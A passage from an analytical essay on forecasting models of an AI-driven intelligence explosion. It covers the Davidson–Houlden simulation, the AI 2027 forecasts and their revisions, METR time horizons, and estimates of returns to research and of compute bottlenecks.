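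The Epoch team gives several reasons to doubt much of its model's output. The planner in the model may misrepresent the pace and pattern of AI progress, because real companies compete and may delay or rush products. Leaving out the supply of training data could make the automation dates too early. Representing all algorithmic progress with one number could make those dates too early or too late, particularly since delays in moving data between chips may severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. The growth figures could be too low, because the model omits AI's contribution to research in other fields.

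*GATE* leaves out that research partly for a mathematical reason. Including it would produce hyperbolic growth under many plausible settings. This implies unbounded consumption, and a planner who maximises consumption can't easily compare paths that are all infinite. *GATE* is therefore no evidence against a finite-time singularity, because it omits one of the most likely causes. Its developers also want to check whether growth levels off after full automation, as it tends to in models of this type.

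### After AI research is automated

The two models described so far deal mainly with the approach to full automation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts when an AI company has automated all of its own research. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Its stock of chips stays fixed from then on. The scenario also assumes that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice, and that better software keeps improving AI's abilities as much as it has in recent years.

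The mathematics is the Jones equation from the previous section, with research effort now made up of labour and computing power:

dS/dt = a·R^λ·S^(1−β), with R = L^α·C^(1−α)

S is the level of software, L is research labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, and a is a constant. The exponent α is the weight of labour in research, while λ and β have the same roles as before. Because AI does the research, L rises in proportion to S, and C doesn't change. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λα−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden rewrite this with two quantities that are easier to estimate:

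next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)), with p = λα and r = λα/β

Here r is the returns to research, counting only research labour as the input, and progress again speeds up only if r is above 1. The other quantity, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if parallel labour suddenly doubles, and it affects how strongly the pace changes.

In the paper, "software" doubles when an improvement is as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software in this sense has recently doubled about every three months. They started from a doubling time of eight or nine months for training efficiency, cut it to six to allow for improvements made after the main training, and then halved it because a more capable model is worth more than a second copy of the old one.

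The simulation needs four uncertain inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Surveys of AI researchers and a simple formula |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Data on computer vision, then adjusted |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with human learning, plus guesswork |
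| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumed values of λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5 |

An earlier survey asked five researchers how much this much extra labour would speed up AI progress as a whole. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with an average of about 5, which corresponds to 10 times for software alone. When the same people estimated each source of speed-up separately, the total came to 28. The formula gives 15, from multiplying 30^0.3 (2.8) for 30 times as many researchers by 30^0.5 (5.5) for 30 times the thinking speed. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 for the initial speed-up because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

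The value for the returns to research starts at 1.4, an estimate for computer vision. Five adjustments then change it to a final value of 1.2, after a peak of 4.

The distance to the limits is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ operations, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴, so AI could become roughly ten thousand times more efficient just by matching people. They then list seven ways AI could do better than a human brain. For example, people see too little data for the size of their brains (a possible gain of 10 to 100,000 times), much of what they see is irrelevant to their work (3 to 10 times), and evolution may have missed better learning algorithms (3 to 30 times). Multiplying all seven gains gives between four and fourteen factors of ten, but they found the top of that range too high and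 cut it to ten. Adding the two to six factors of ten for matching people brings the total to six to sixteen. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so each factor of ten counts as one year of progress.

The program is a four-line loop. Each pass doubles software, moves the clock forward by the current doubling time, calculates the next doubling time, and lowers r by a fixed amount chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit of software. Davidson and Houlden admit that r might instead fall much earlier, or hardly at all until software is close to the limit.

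### A worked example

With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling of software takes three months divided by 8, or about 11 days. The table keeps p at 0.3 and r constant to show the effect of r alone.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | 1st doubling | 11th doubling | 21st doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9.3% longer | 11.4 days | 27.8 days | 67.8 days |
| 1.2 | 3.4% shorter | 11.4 days | 8.1 days | 5.7 days |
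| 3 | 12.9% shorter | 11.4 days | 2.9 days | 0.7 days |

At the median r of 1.2, progress accelerates slowly. Software has to double twenty times, a millionfold improvement, before the pace of progress doubles. At an r of 3, it takes only five doublings. The value of p matters just as much. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, with r at about 1.4, each doubling took 76 per cent as long as the last. They used a value of 1.40 for λ, their equivalent of p. With Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.3, each doubling would take 94 per cent as long as the last.

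Even slow acceleration can lead to a singularity in theory. If r stayed at 1.2, software would become infinite after about eleven months, because the first doublings are already so short. The fall in r prevents this. The model assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software, so a year of overall progress equals eight doublings of software, and the median limit of eleven years of overall progress is 88 doublings away. On that path, r drops below 1 after about fifteen doublings, when a doubling takes 8.6 days, and progress then slows. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, which equals about 4.4 years of overall progress, compared with four years if the pace had stayed at its starting level.

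The feedback loop therefore adds very little in the median case, and most of the compression comes from the initial jump in speed. That jump also accounts for most of the paper's headline probabilities. In the table below, the middle column shows the results of the full simulation. The right-hand column shows what the range of initial speed-ups alone would imply if the pace never changed afterwards and software could improve without limit.

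| Overall AI progress | Full simulation | Pace fixed at its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the runs that speed up and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. The loop makes a clear difference only to short bursts, where it doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months. Davidson and Houlden count three years as the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. They round their one-year results to 60 and 20 per cent and say nobody should trust the exact numbers. Their figures cover only progress from software, so any growth in computing power would add to it.

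Davidson and Houlden also tried two variations. In the first, developers have to train each new generation of AI from scratch and use some of their software gains to shorten training. This hardly changes the results, but it assumes that training can keep getting shorter as progress speeds up, which Ord doubts. In the second, AI takes over research gradually during the five years before full automation. Software then starts further from its limits, and the median r rises to 1.7. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. They say that their conclusion still holds, and the outcome is still less likely than not, but its probability is nearly twice the original figure.

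### Does the formality mislead?

When the paper came out, one reader objected in the public discussion that it had far more mathematical detail than its evidence could support. The reader asked why better learning algorithms should give a gain of 3 to 30 times, rather than 300 or three million, when known physical limits would allow any of these. Other inputs came from asking five people to guess. The reader feared that people who saw equations, probability distributions and thousands of simulated runs would take the formality itself as evidence and might base important decisions on it.

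Davidson replied that the model was only four lines long and that the paper was long because he had tried to estimate each input from several angles. He agreed that the 3-to-30 range was especially poorly grounded and that the uncertainty about the limits was wider than his simulation allowed. He promised more qualifications and removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as a study of exactly how big the explosion would be. He said an earlier draft had contained more caveats, but reviewers had found them excessive. He defended keeping the simulation, saying that without it he would understand the consequences of his own guesses less well and other people could not put in their own numbers. He also thought the estimates were somewhat informative. For example, ten orders of magnitude is a very large improvement by the standards of past technology, which is a reason to expect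 returns to fall before software gets that far.

Both have a point, and a test from the same discussion helps separate the stronger results from the weaker ones. Another reader found that the high ends of the seven ranges had been multiplied wrongly, and thought the resulting limit wasn't obviously too high. Davidson reran the model with up to sixteen orders of magnitude beyond human learning instead of ten. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely moved. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points from the high teens, and the chance of more than fifteen years' progress in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10 per cent.

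The objection therefore applies most strongly to the extreme outcomes, whose probabilities depend on a limit that nobody knows how to estimate. The chance of three years' progress in one does not depend on that limit, but it depends heavily on the initial speed-up. Changing the range for that input from 2–32 to 1–16 would cut the fixed-pace chance from 60 per cent to 35. As Davidson says, a good reason to write the model down is that it lets readers see this kind of dependence. The dependence is also a reason to read the 60 per cent as a summary of what a few researchers expect from a much larger workforce.

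## AI 2027 and its revisions: a forecast built on benchmark trends

Davidson's model and GATE both estimate the distance to full automation by comparing AI with the human brain. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, relies mainly on trends in what AI can already do. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Alongside the story, the group published forecasts of when this process could start and how fast it would go. It has since revised its dates four times.

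### METR's time horizon

The trend behind the first forecast comes from METR. Its researchers collect tasks, mainly in programming and machine-learning research, and time skilled people doing them. The original set combined three benchmarks, and its tasks took people from a few seconds to a day or more. METR gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which this curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success.

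For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, the 50 per cent horizon was about an hour and the 80 per cent horizon about 15 minutes. One curve that passes through both points is

P = 1/(1 + t/60)

where P is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. It gives the model a 20 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for an hour, since it may finish such tasks in minutes. The people METR timed were also new to the tasks, so horizons would be shorter if METR compared AI with experts on familiar work.

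In METR's first results, which covered 11 models, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but about every three and a half months in the last year or so of that period. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns against trusting time horizons above 16 hours, because its current task set has few tasks that long. If the curve keeps the shape given above, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 67 per cent of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent. If METR had fifteen eight-hour tasks, the two models would differ by two successes, so luck on two tasks could double the measured horizon.

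Longer tasks would help, but they cost more to build and to time. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo worried that METR would have nearly given up measuring horizons by 2027, when people would most need to know whether they were rising very fast. He also noted that the people METR had timed on the longer tasks were more skilled, and that a model can improve on some tasks and still get a shorter horizon because of how METR fits the curve.

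### How the trend became a date

The April 2025 timelines forecast concerned the arrival of the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extrapolates the 80 per cent horizon from 15 minutes to the length such an AI would need. Eli Lifland put that length at ten years of working time, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. They split most of their probability roughly equally between two curves. In one, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. In the other, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

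| 80% horizon required | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No finite number | Never | 45 months |

The forecasters then added a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and shortened the whole timeline because they expected AI to speed up research along the way. Their multiplier for this speedup started at about 1.1 and grew smoothly to a much higher value by the time the superhuman coder arrived. They applied it to half of AI progress and attributed the other half to more computing power.

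Their preferred method, called benchmarks and gaps, started from the date when AI would match the best people on a set of research tasks. It then added estimates of how long AI would take to get from there to real work. The two methods gave medians in 2027 and 2028. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, so the story was set in a year they considered plausible but earlier than both of their medians.

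A separate takeoff forecast covered what would follow. For each step between milestones, the group estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then divided that time by an assumed speed-up. For example, suppose a step would take human researchers eight years, and AI speeds up the work fourfold at the start and sixteenfold by the end. If the speed-up grows exponentially with progress, the step takes about 13 months. The estimates of human research time and of the speed-up were both largely guesses, since nobody has seen an AI company work without human researchers. In the story, all the steps from automated coding to superintelligence fit into 2027.

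### titotal's critique

The timelines forecast drew its most detailed criticism from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) turned the verbal description of the accelerating curve into an equation. With H as the horizon in minutes and t as the number of months since the start, it is

H = 15/(1 − t/45)^6.58

This is a finite-time singularity, in almost the same form as von Foerster's population formula. The curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. That figure is the first doubling time, 4.5 months, divided by 0.1, the fraction by which each successive doubling time shrinks. If AI had started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a 60-billionfold difference, the curve would reach Jurkovic's threshold only about 15 months later.

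The result therefore depends largely on the 10 per cent figure, yet the original simulation gave it no range of uncertainty, and titotal found little justification for it. At 2 per cent, the projection would take almost nineteen years to reach infinity.

The historical data were not enough to determine the shape of the trend either. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With so few data points, METR's decision to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential looks sensible.

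titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that the AI multiplier on research had been around 0.6 in 2022, compared with 1.1 in 2025, so that AI tools had nearly doubled the pace of algorithmic progress. Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had raised it by 3 to 30 per cent. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, titotal found that the forecasters had fitted a curve to the research benchmark but then typed in dates of their own. A widely shared graph labelled as the AI 2027 prediction didn't come from the model either, as Lifland confirmed.

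The AI Futures Project accepted several of these points in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal $500. Running the model backwards had exposed a bug, and fixing it moved the median by nine months. With Lifland's inputs, fixing all the errors found by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to 30 per cent.

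The group stood by the accelerating curve and now thought it deserved more weight than the original 45 per cent. It argued that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. It also argued that later doublings should be easier, because very long tasks require much the same skills as one another. But the group had conceded in its original write-up that the horizon might never become infinite, because METR measures success rather than superiority to people, and success rates may keep falling as tasks get longer. titotal objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, would mean completing tasks that take a person for ever. Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, that is no reason to prefer a curve that reaches infinity in four years over one that takes nineteen.

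The group also defended modelling itself, arguing that people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI will arrive, and that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone. That is a fair reason to publish a flawed model, though titotal mainly objected to basing life decisions on the result.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both of its forecasts with a single model and a new set of milestones.

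| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace all the programmers at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Replace its human researchers as well |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top human experts at virtually every cognitive task |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional |

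An AC is slightly easier to achieve than the old superhuman coder, because it doesn't have to be as fast or as cheap.

The first stage of the model still extrapolates METR's time-horizon trend, but against effective compute instead of calendar time. If companies add chips or staff more slowly, the trend slows too. The second stage runs from the automated coder (AC) to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and depends on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The third covers what happens once people are no longer needed for AI research. The old forecasts of timelines and takeoff were separate, but this model uses the same equations throughout, so an input that brings the AC sooner usually also makes the takeoff faster.

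In the third stage, AI's research taste improves while new ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, if only taste improves, each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes 20 per cent longer than the last, so the loop can't sustain itself. The doublings get shorter in 38 per cent of the simulated runs. In the April forecast, each doubling took only about 70 per cent as long as the one before. Continued growth in computing power still speeds up takeoff in the new model, whose results range from a few months between SAR and ASI to an acceleration that fades.

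With Lifland's median inputs, the new model's forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2031. That is three to five years later than the old model's dates, which were January 2027 with the accelerating curve and September 2028 with the exponential. About two of the five years came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. The old model omitted diminishing returns to software research by mistake, which inflated early speed-ups. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about one year, and the need for computing power to run experiments added about another. The last year came from updated estimates, mostly of how fast horizons grow. The group says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

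### Four revisions

The table gives the forecasters' own medians, which include adjustments for whatever they think the models leave out.

| Date | Milestone | Median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2030 | First forecast |
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland mid-2032 | New model with weaker early automation and slower growth in inputs |
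| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo mid-2028, with a similar shift for Lifland | Faster METR trend, new AI models, a lower threshold |
| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Two further methods, based on programmers' productivity and on revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR | All authors in 2027; Lifland previously about 2030 | Mainly METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

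*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, lowered the estimates of the current doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder (AC) would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the shorter horizon requirement alone brings the forecast date for an AC forward by about six months.

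By August the group regarded the horizon as a weak basis for dates, because nobody knows what horizon an AC would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2 and assumed that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. He also assumed that the gain over working without AI, which is the uplift minus 1, would double every five months. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

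The weak point is the estimate of today's uplift. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had estimated their own uplift at about 4. Kokotajlo's date moves to spring 2030 with a starting value of 1.04 and to autumn 2027 with a starting value of 4.

Estimates based on uplift, revenue and METR's time horizon gave similar dates for the AC, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest support, because the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods. The group admits that it may have unintentionally favoured its existing views.

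The November revision came less than three months later. METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets.

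They therefore kept only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate. The median date for an SAR in those runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now expect an SAR in 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

The filtered result deserves less trust than the simpler ones. At most one run in 25 passed the filter, so the February date comes from combinations of inputs that Lifland and colleagues had considered improbable. A surprise of this size may also mean that the equations are wrong, and selecting runs would not fix them. When the team also required the runs to match a smaller AI speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later. They tried to work out why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

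### How the 2025 predictions turned out

Besides its dates, the scenario contained many smaller predictions that people can already check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. If the scenario expected a gain to take twelve months and it took sixteen, the pace was 75 per cent. In February 2026 they averaged the results by category, put the overall pace at about 65 per cent, and judged most of the qualitative predictions on track. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave 75 per cent, and the median prediction was at 84 per cent.

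The AI Futures Project later raised the overall figure to about 75 per cent, and in August it gave a range of 70 to 90 after dropping some older predictions and revising how it estimated uplift. At 75 per cent, the AC would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario did worse on politics. It predicted that China would merge its AI companies' efforts into a national project by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of that. The scenario's largest numerical error was overestimating how prominent AI would become in a survey of public opinion.

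This record is better than that of most long-range forecasts described so far, but the forecasters graded themselves, and results varied widely around the average. The blog Second Thoughts notes that in the February grading, AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17 per cent of what the scenario predicted. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the average. Company revenue was at 80 per cent of the prediction and later exceeded it.

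The speed-up of research matters most for an intelligence explosion. Nine months after that grading, the same group estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons don't use exactly the same measure, but a real change that large in nine months would still be remarkable. Part of the apparent change probably reflects how hard the speed-up is to measure.

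### What the swings show

Critics took the first delay as a refutation. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus argued in November 2025 that the whole idea had never had a sound basis. A year later, the same forecasters had moved their forecast back to 2027. Forecasters who respond to evidence will sometimes have to reverse, so these revisions should be judged by whether each was in proportion to the evidence for it.

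The December 2025 delay came mostly from correcting mistakes in the model, so it is weak evidence about AI. It also shows that a model's stated range can omit the largest source of error, flaws in the model itself. Lifland had allowed for such flaws in April by setting his own median later than his model's, and his personal forecast then moved about half as much as the model's.

The November change is harder to defend in full. In August Lifland had given the AC, which must come before an SAR, only a 10 per cent chance of arriving by June 2027. Suppose this meant a 15 per cent chance of an SAR by the end of that year. To raise that chance above 50 per cent, the new evidence would have to be about six times as likely if an SAR is coming in 2027 as if it isn't. METR's estimate favours early dates, but METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Mother Jones' *The AI safety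 community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data.

The estimate also depends on a few recent data points. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the publicly released models alone could still be read as showing a single jump with no change in the underlying rate, but that the acceleration becomes clear once METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models. He agrees with the shorter timelines but thinks forecasters should have adopted them months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying. He still puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI's performance on real research tasks at OpenAI is falling further behind these extrapolations.

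The swings therefore seem to come partly from real news and partly from the method. The forecasters responded to the news and published their reasons each time, but a slightly different doubling time or threshold can also move the date by a year.

The evidence is weakest for the later milestones. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, which doesn't show whether an SAR would soon lead to AI that masters every other field. People who expect a long delay usually expect it between these two stages, for example because AI would first have to collect data from outside AI research. Someone can therefore accept an SAR in 2027 without expecting TED-AI in the same year.

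The end of 2027 may not be a clear test of the forecast either. Since August the group's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible, and in November its members called for a pause. If companies or governments slow development, the lack of an SAR by then would not show that the forecast was wrong.

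## Estimates of whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

The forecasts in the previous section mostly concern when AI might take over AI research. Whether progress would then keep speeding up on its own depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which several groups have tried to estimate from data. Some consider a future in which AI does all the research, while others consider the present, when people still do much of it. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself today but strong enough after full automation.

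### Returns to research

Returns to research, r, compare the doublings of algorithmic efficiency with those of cumulative research input. If research input grows at a steady rate, its cumulative total grows at the same rate, so r is one growth rate divided by another:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

In the Jones equation, this ratio, r, equals λ/β whenever efficiency grows at a steady rate. After full automation, growth accelerates if r is above 1.

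Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared ways of estimating r in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The crudest is the plain ratio, which uses only average growth, while regression, maximum likelihood and Bayesian methods also use the fluctuations in a series. They estimated r at about 0.8 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually complete development records, and about 1.4 for computer vision, which Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses as its starting value. These estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty around such estimates is often wide enough to include values on both sides.

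Better statistical methods can't fully make up for smooth data. The pairs λ = 1.4, β = 1 and λ = 0.3, β = 0.21 both give an r of 1.4 and fit a history of steady growth equally well, but the first implies a much sharper acceleration after full automation. The historical record is therefore better evidence of whether progress would accelerate than of how sharply.

The best-known attempt for language models is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They collected estimates of how quickly efficiency doubled in several fields.

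| Field | Doubling time of efficiency |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Translation, training | 4 to 6 months |
| The game of Go, training | 4 months |
| The video game Dota, training | 25 days |
| Language models, training, 2012–2023 | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) |
| Language models, cost of running, since late 2021 | 3.6 months |

The estimates for translation and games are rough and cover short periods. A wider survey of algorithms, most of them outside AI, found almost no improvement on large problems in nearly half the classes it covered. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models. They thought the eight-month estimate was too slow because it leaves out improvements made after the main training, and the 3.6-month estimate was too fast because it includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settled on about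 six months.

They measured research input by the number of researchers and concluded that efficiency has probably grown faster than this input, which would put r above 1. How far r exceeds 1 depends on who counts as a researcher. According to Cunningham and colleagues, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI grew an estimated two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. To calculate r, the table converts the range of doubling times for language models into rates of efficiency growth and divides them by the rates of staff growth.

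| Efficiency doubles every | r if staff double each year | r if staff triple each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| 14 months | 0.86 | 0.54 |

The data are even weaker than this table suggests. The efficiency series ends in 2023, while the staff figures begin in 2022 and include people who do no research. The two companies also build on ideas from a much larger field, and if the whole field grew more slowly than their staff, the true r would be higher.

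A more serious problem is that researchers also had far more computing power each year. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by weighting the growth of each input by its share of research spending. They reason that a company that spends its money well will spend most on the inputs that add most. Suppose staff double each year, chips grow 3.3-fold, and salaries make up a third of the cost. Research input then grows 2.8-fold a year, and if efficiency triples each year, r is about 1.07. Counting staff alone would give 1.6.

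An explosion on a fixed stock of chips would also increase only one of these inputs, labour. If labour keeps a weight of one-third, each doubling of labour would bring 0.36 doublings of efficiency, far too few to sustain the loop. That weight therefore matters as much as r, and it can change as labour becomes abundant.

### Whether research labour can replace experiments

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. If every idea requires a certain number of experiments, a large increase in AI labour would soon run into a shortage of chips, and the acceleration would peter out. But more labour might also reduce the need for experiments, because researchers with more time to think can choose and design them better. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures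 how easily one input can replace the other. Labour can make up for scarce computing power if σ is above 1, but soon can't if σ is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that companies respond to prices, so that when computing power becomes cheaper relative to researchers, companies use more of it per researcher. The strength of that response reveals σ:

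ln(C/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/p)

C is computing power for research, L is the number of researchers, w is their wage and p is the price of a unit of computing power. In this version, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at about 2.6, which means computing power and researchers are good substitutes.

In their second version, C is the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can afford, and p is the price of one. They made this change because a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the biggest current training run, and those runs have grown enormously. This time the estimate of σ was about zero, which means that extra labour cannot make up for a lack of experiments.

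The same history can support both answers. In an invented example, wages stay constant, the price of computing power falls by three quarters, and both computing power per researcher and the size of the largest training run grow sixteenfold.

| | Counting computing power | Counting frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | A quarter of what it was | Four times what it was |
| Units per researcher | 16 times as many | No change |
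| Implied σ | 2 | 0 |

Neither way of counting is obviously right. Developers test many ideas on small models and carry over the ones that work to larger models, which favours counting raw computing power. But some ideas fail when scaled up, and others help only at large scale, which favours counting big experiments. The true value probably lies between the two estimates, which fall on either side of the threshold of 1, so they don't settle whether the feedback loop can sustain itself.

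Apart from the disagreement over what to count, the data are thin. They cover four companies that buy chips in much the same market, so most of the variation is over time. Investors' growing enthusiasm over the decade also led companies to buy more chips, which can appear in the regression as a response to prices. Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues that calls these findings inconclusive. The same paper cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The estimate suggests that researchers use experiments heavily, but they might run far fewer if chips were scarce and labour nearly free.

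### Progress that depends on scale

All these estimates treat algorithmic efficiency as one number that applies to models of every size. Hans Gundlach and co-authors tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 to measure how much computation each one saved. Together these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain in training efficiency. From the published literature, the team estimated that innovations it hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. That put the total under a hundredfold, compared with about 22,000-fold in an earlier study of the same period by Ho and others.

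The researchers found most of the missing gain when they trained models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a growing advantage over the LSTM, which it replaced, as they used more computing power. By extrapolating this trend to the largest models and adding estimates from other work, they could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to the transformer. Many of the other innovations they tested helped about equally at every size.

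Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in a small training run, and its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in computing power. In a run a million times larger, the unchanged design would be 128 times as efficient as the old one. Anyone who measures progress at the frontier will credit researchers with the whole gain, although most of it came from using more computing power.

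This is awkward for models in which software races ahead while computing power stands still, such as Davidson and Houlden's. They take the past rate of software progress and assume that research could continue it on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues report the finding as efficiency gains in pretraining, the main training stage, of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If research input tripled each year, those rates imply an r of 0.37 and 0.83. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case:

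capability = min(A, T)·T

A is algorithmic efficiency and T is computing power for training. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing without more chips.

They also make the good point in reply that companies expected to have more chips every year and so looked for algorithms that would work well at larger scale, with little reason to look for others. A company or an AI with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that make good use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress may therefore understate what is possible on fixed hardware. But this reply relies on a rate of progress that no one has measured, while the case for r above 1 rested largely on measured rates.

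### The calibration of September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate concerns the loop as it works today. To measure AI's capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. No model has taken every benchmark, and old benchmarks are too easy for new models, so a simple average would be useless. The ECI instead estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model at the same time. In simplified form,

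expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Models that share some benchmarks link the rest together, much as common opponents let chess players be compared who have never met.

Epoch AI set its scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores have meaning. Naam quotes Epoch's rule of thumb that five points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

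The strength of the loop is the product of three terms, and growth accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

loop strength = returns to research × research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln(efficiency)

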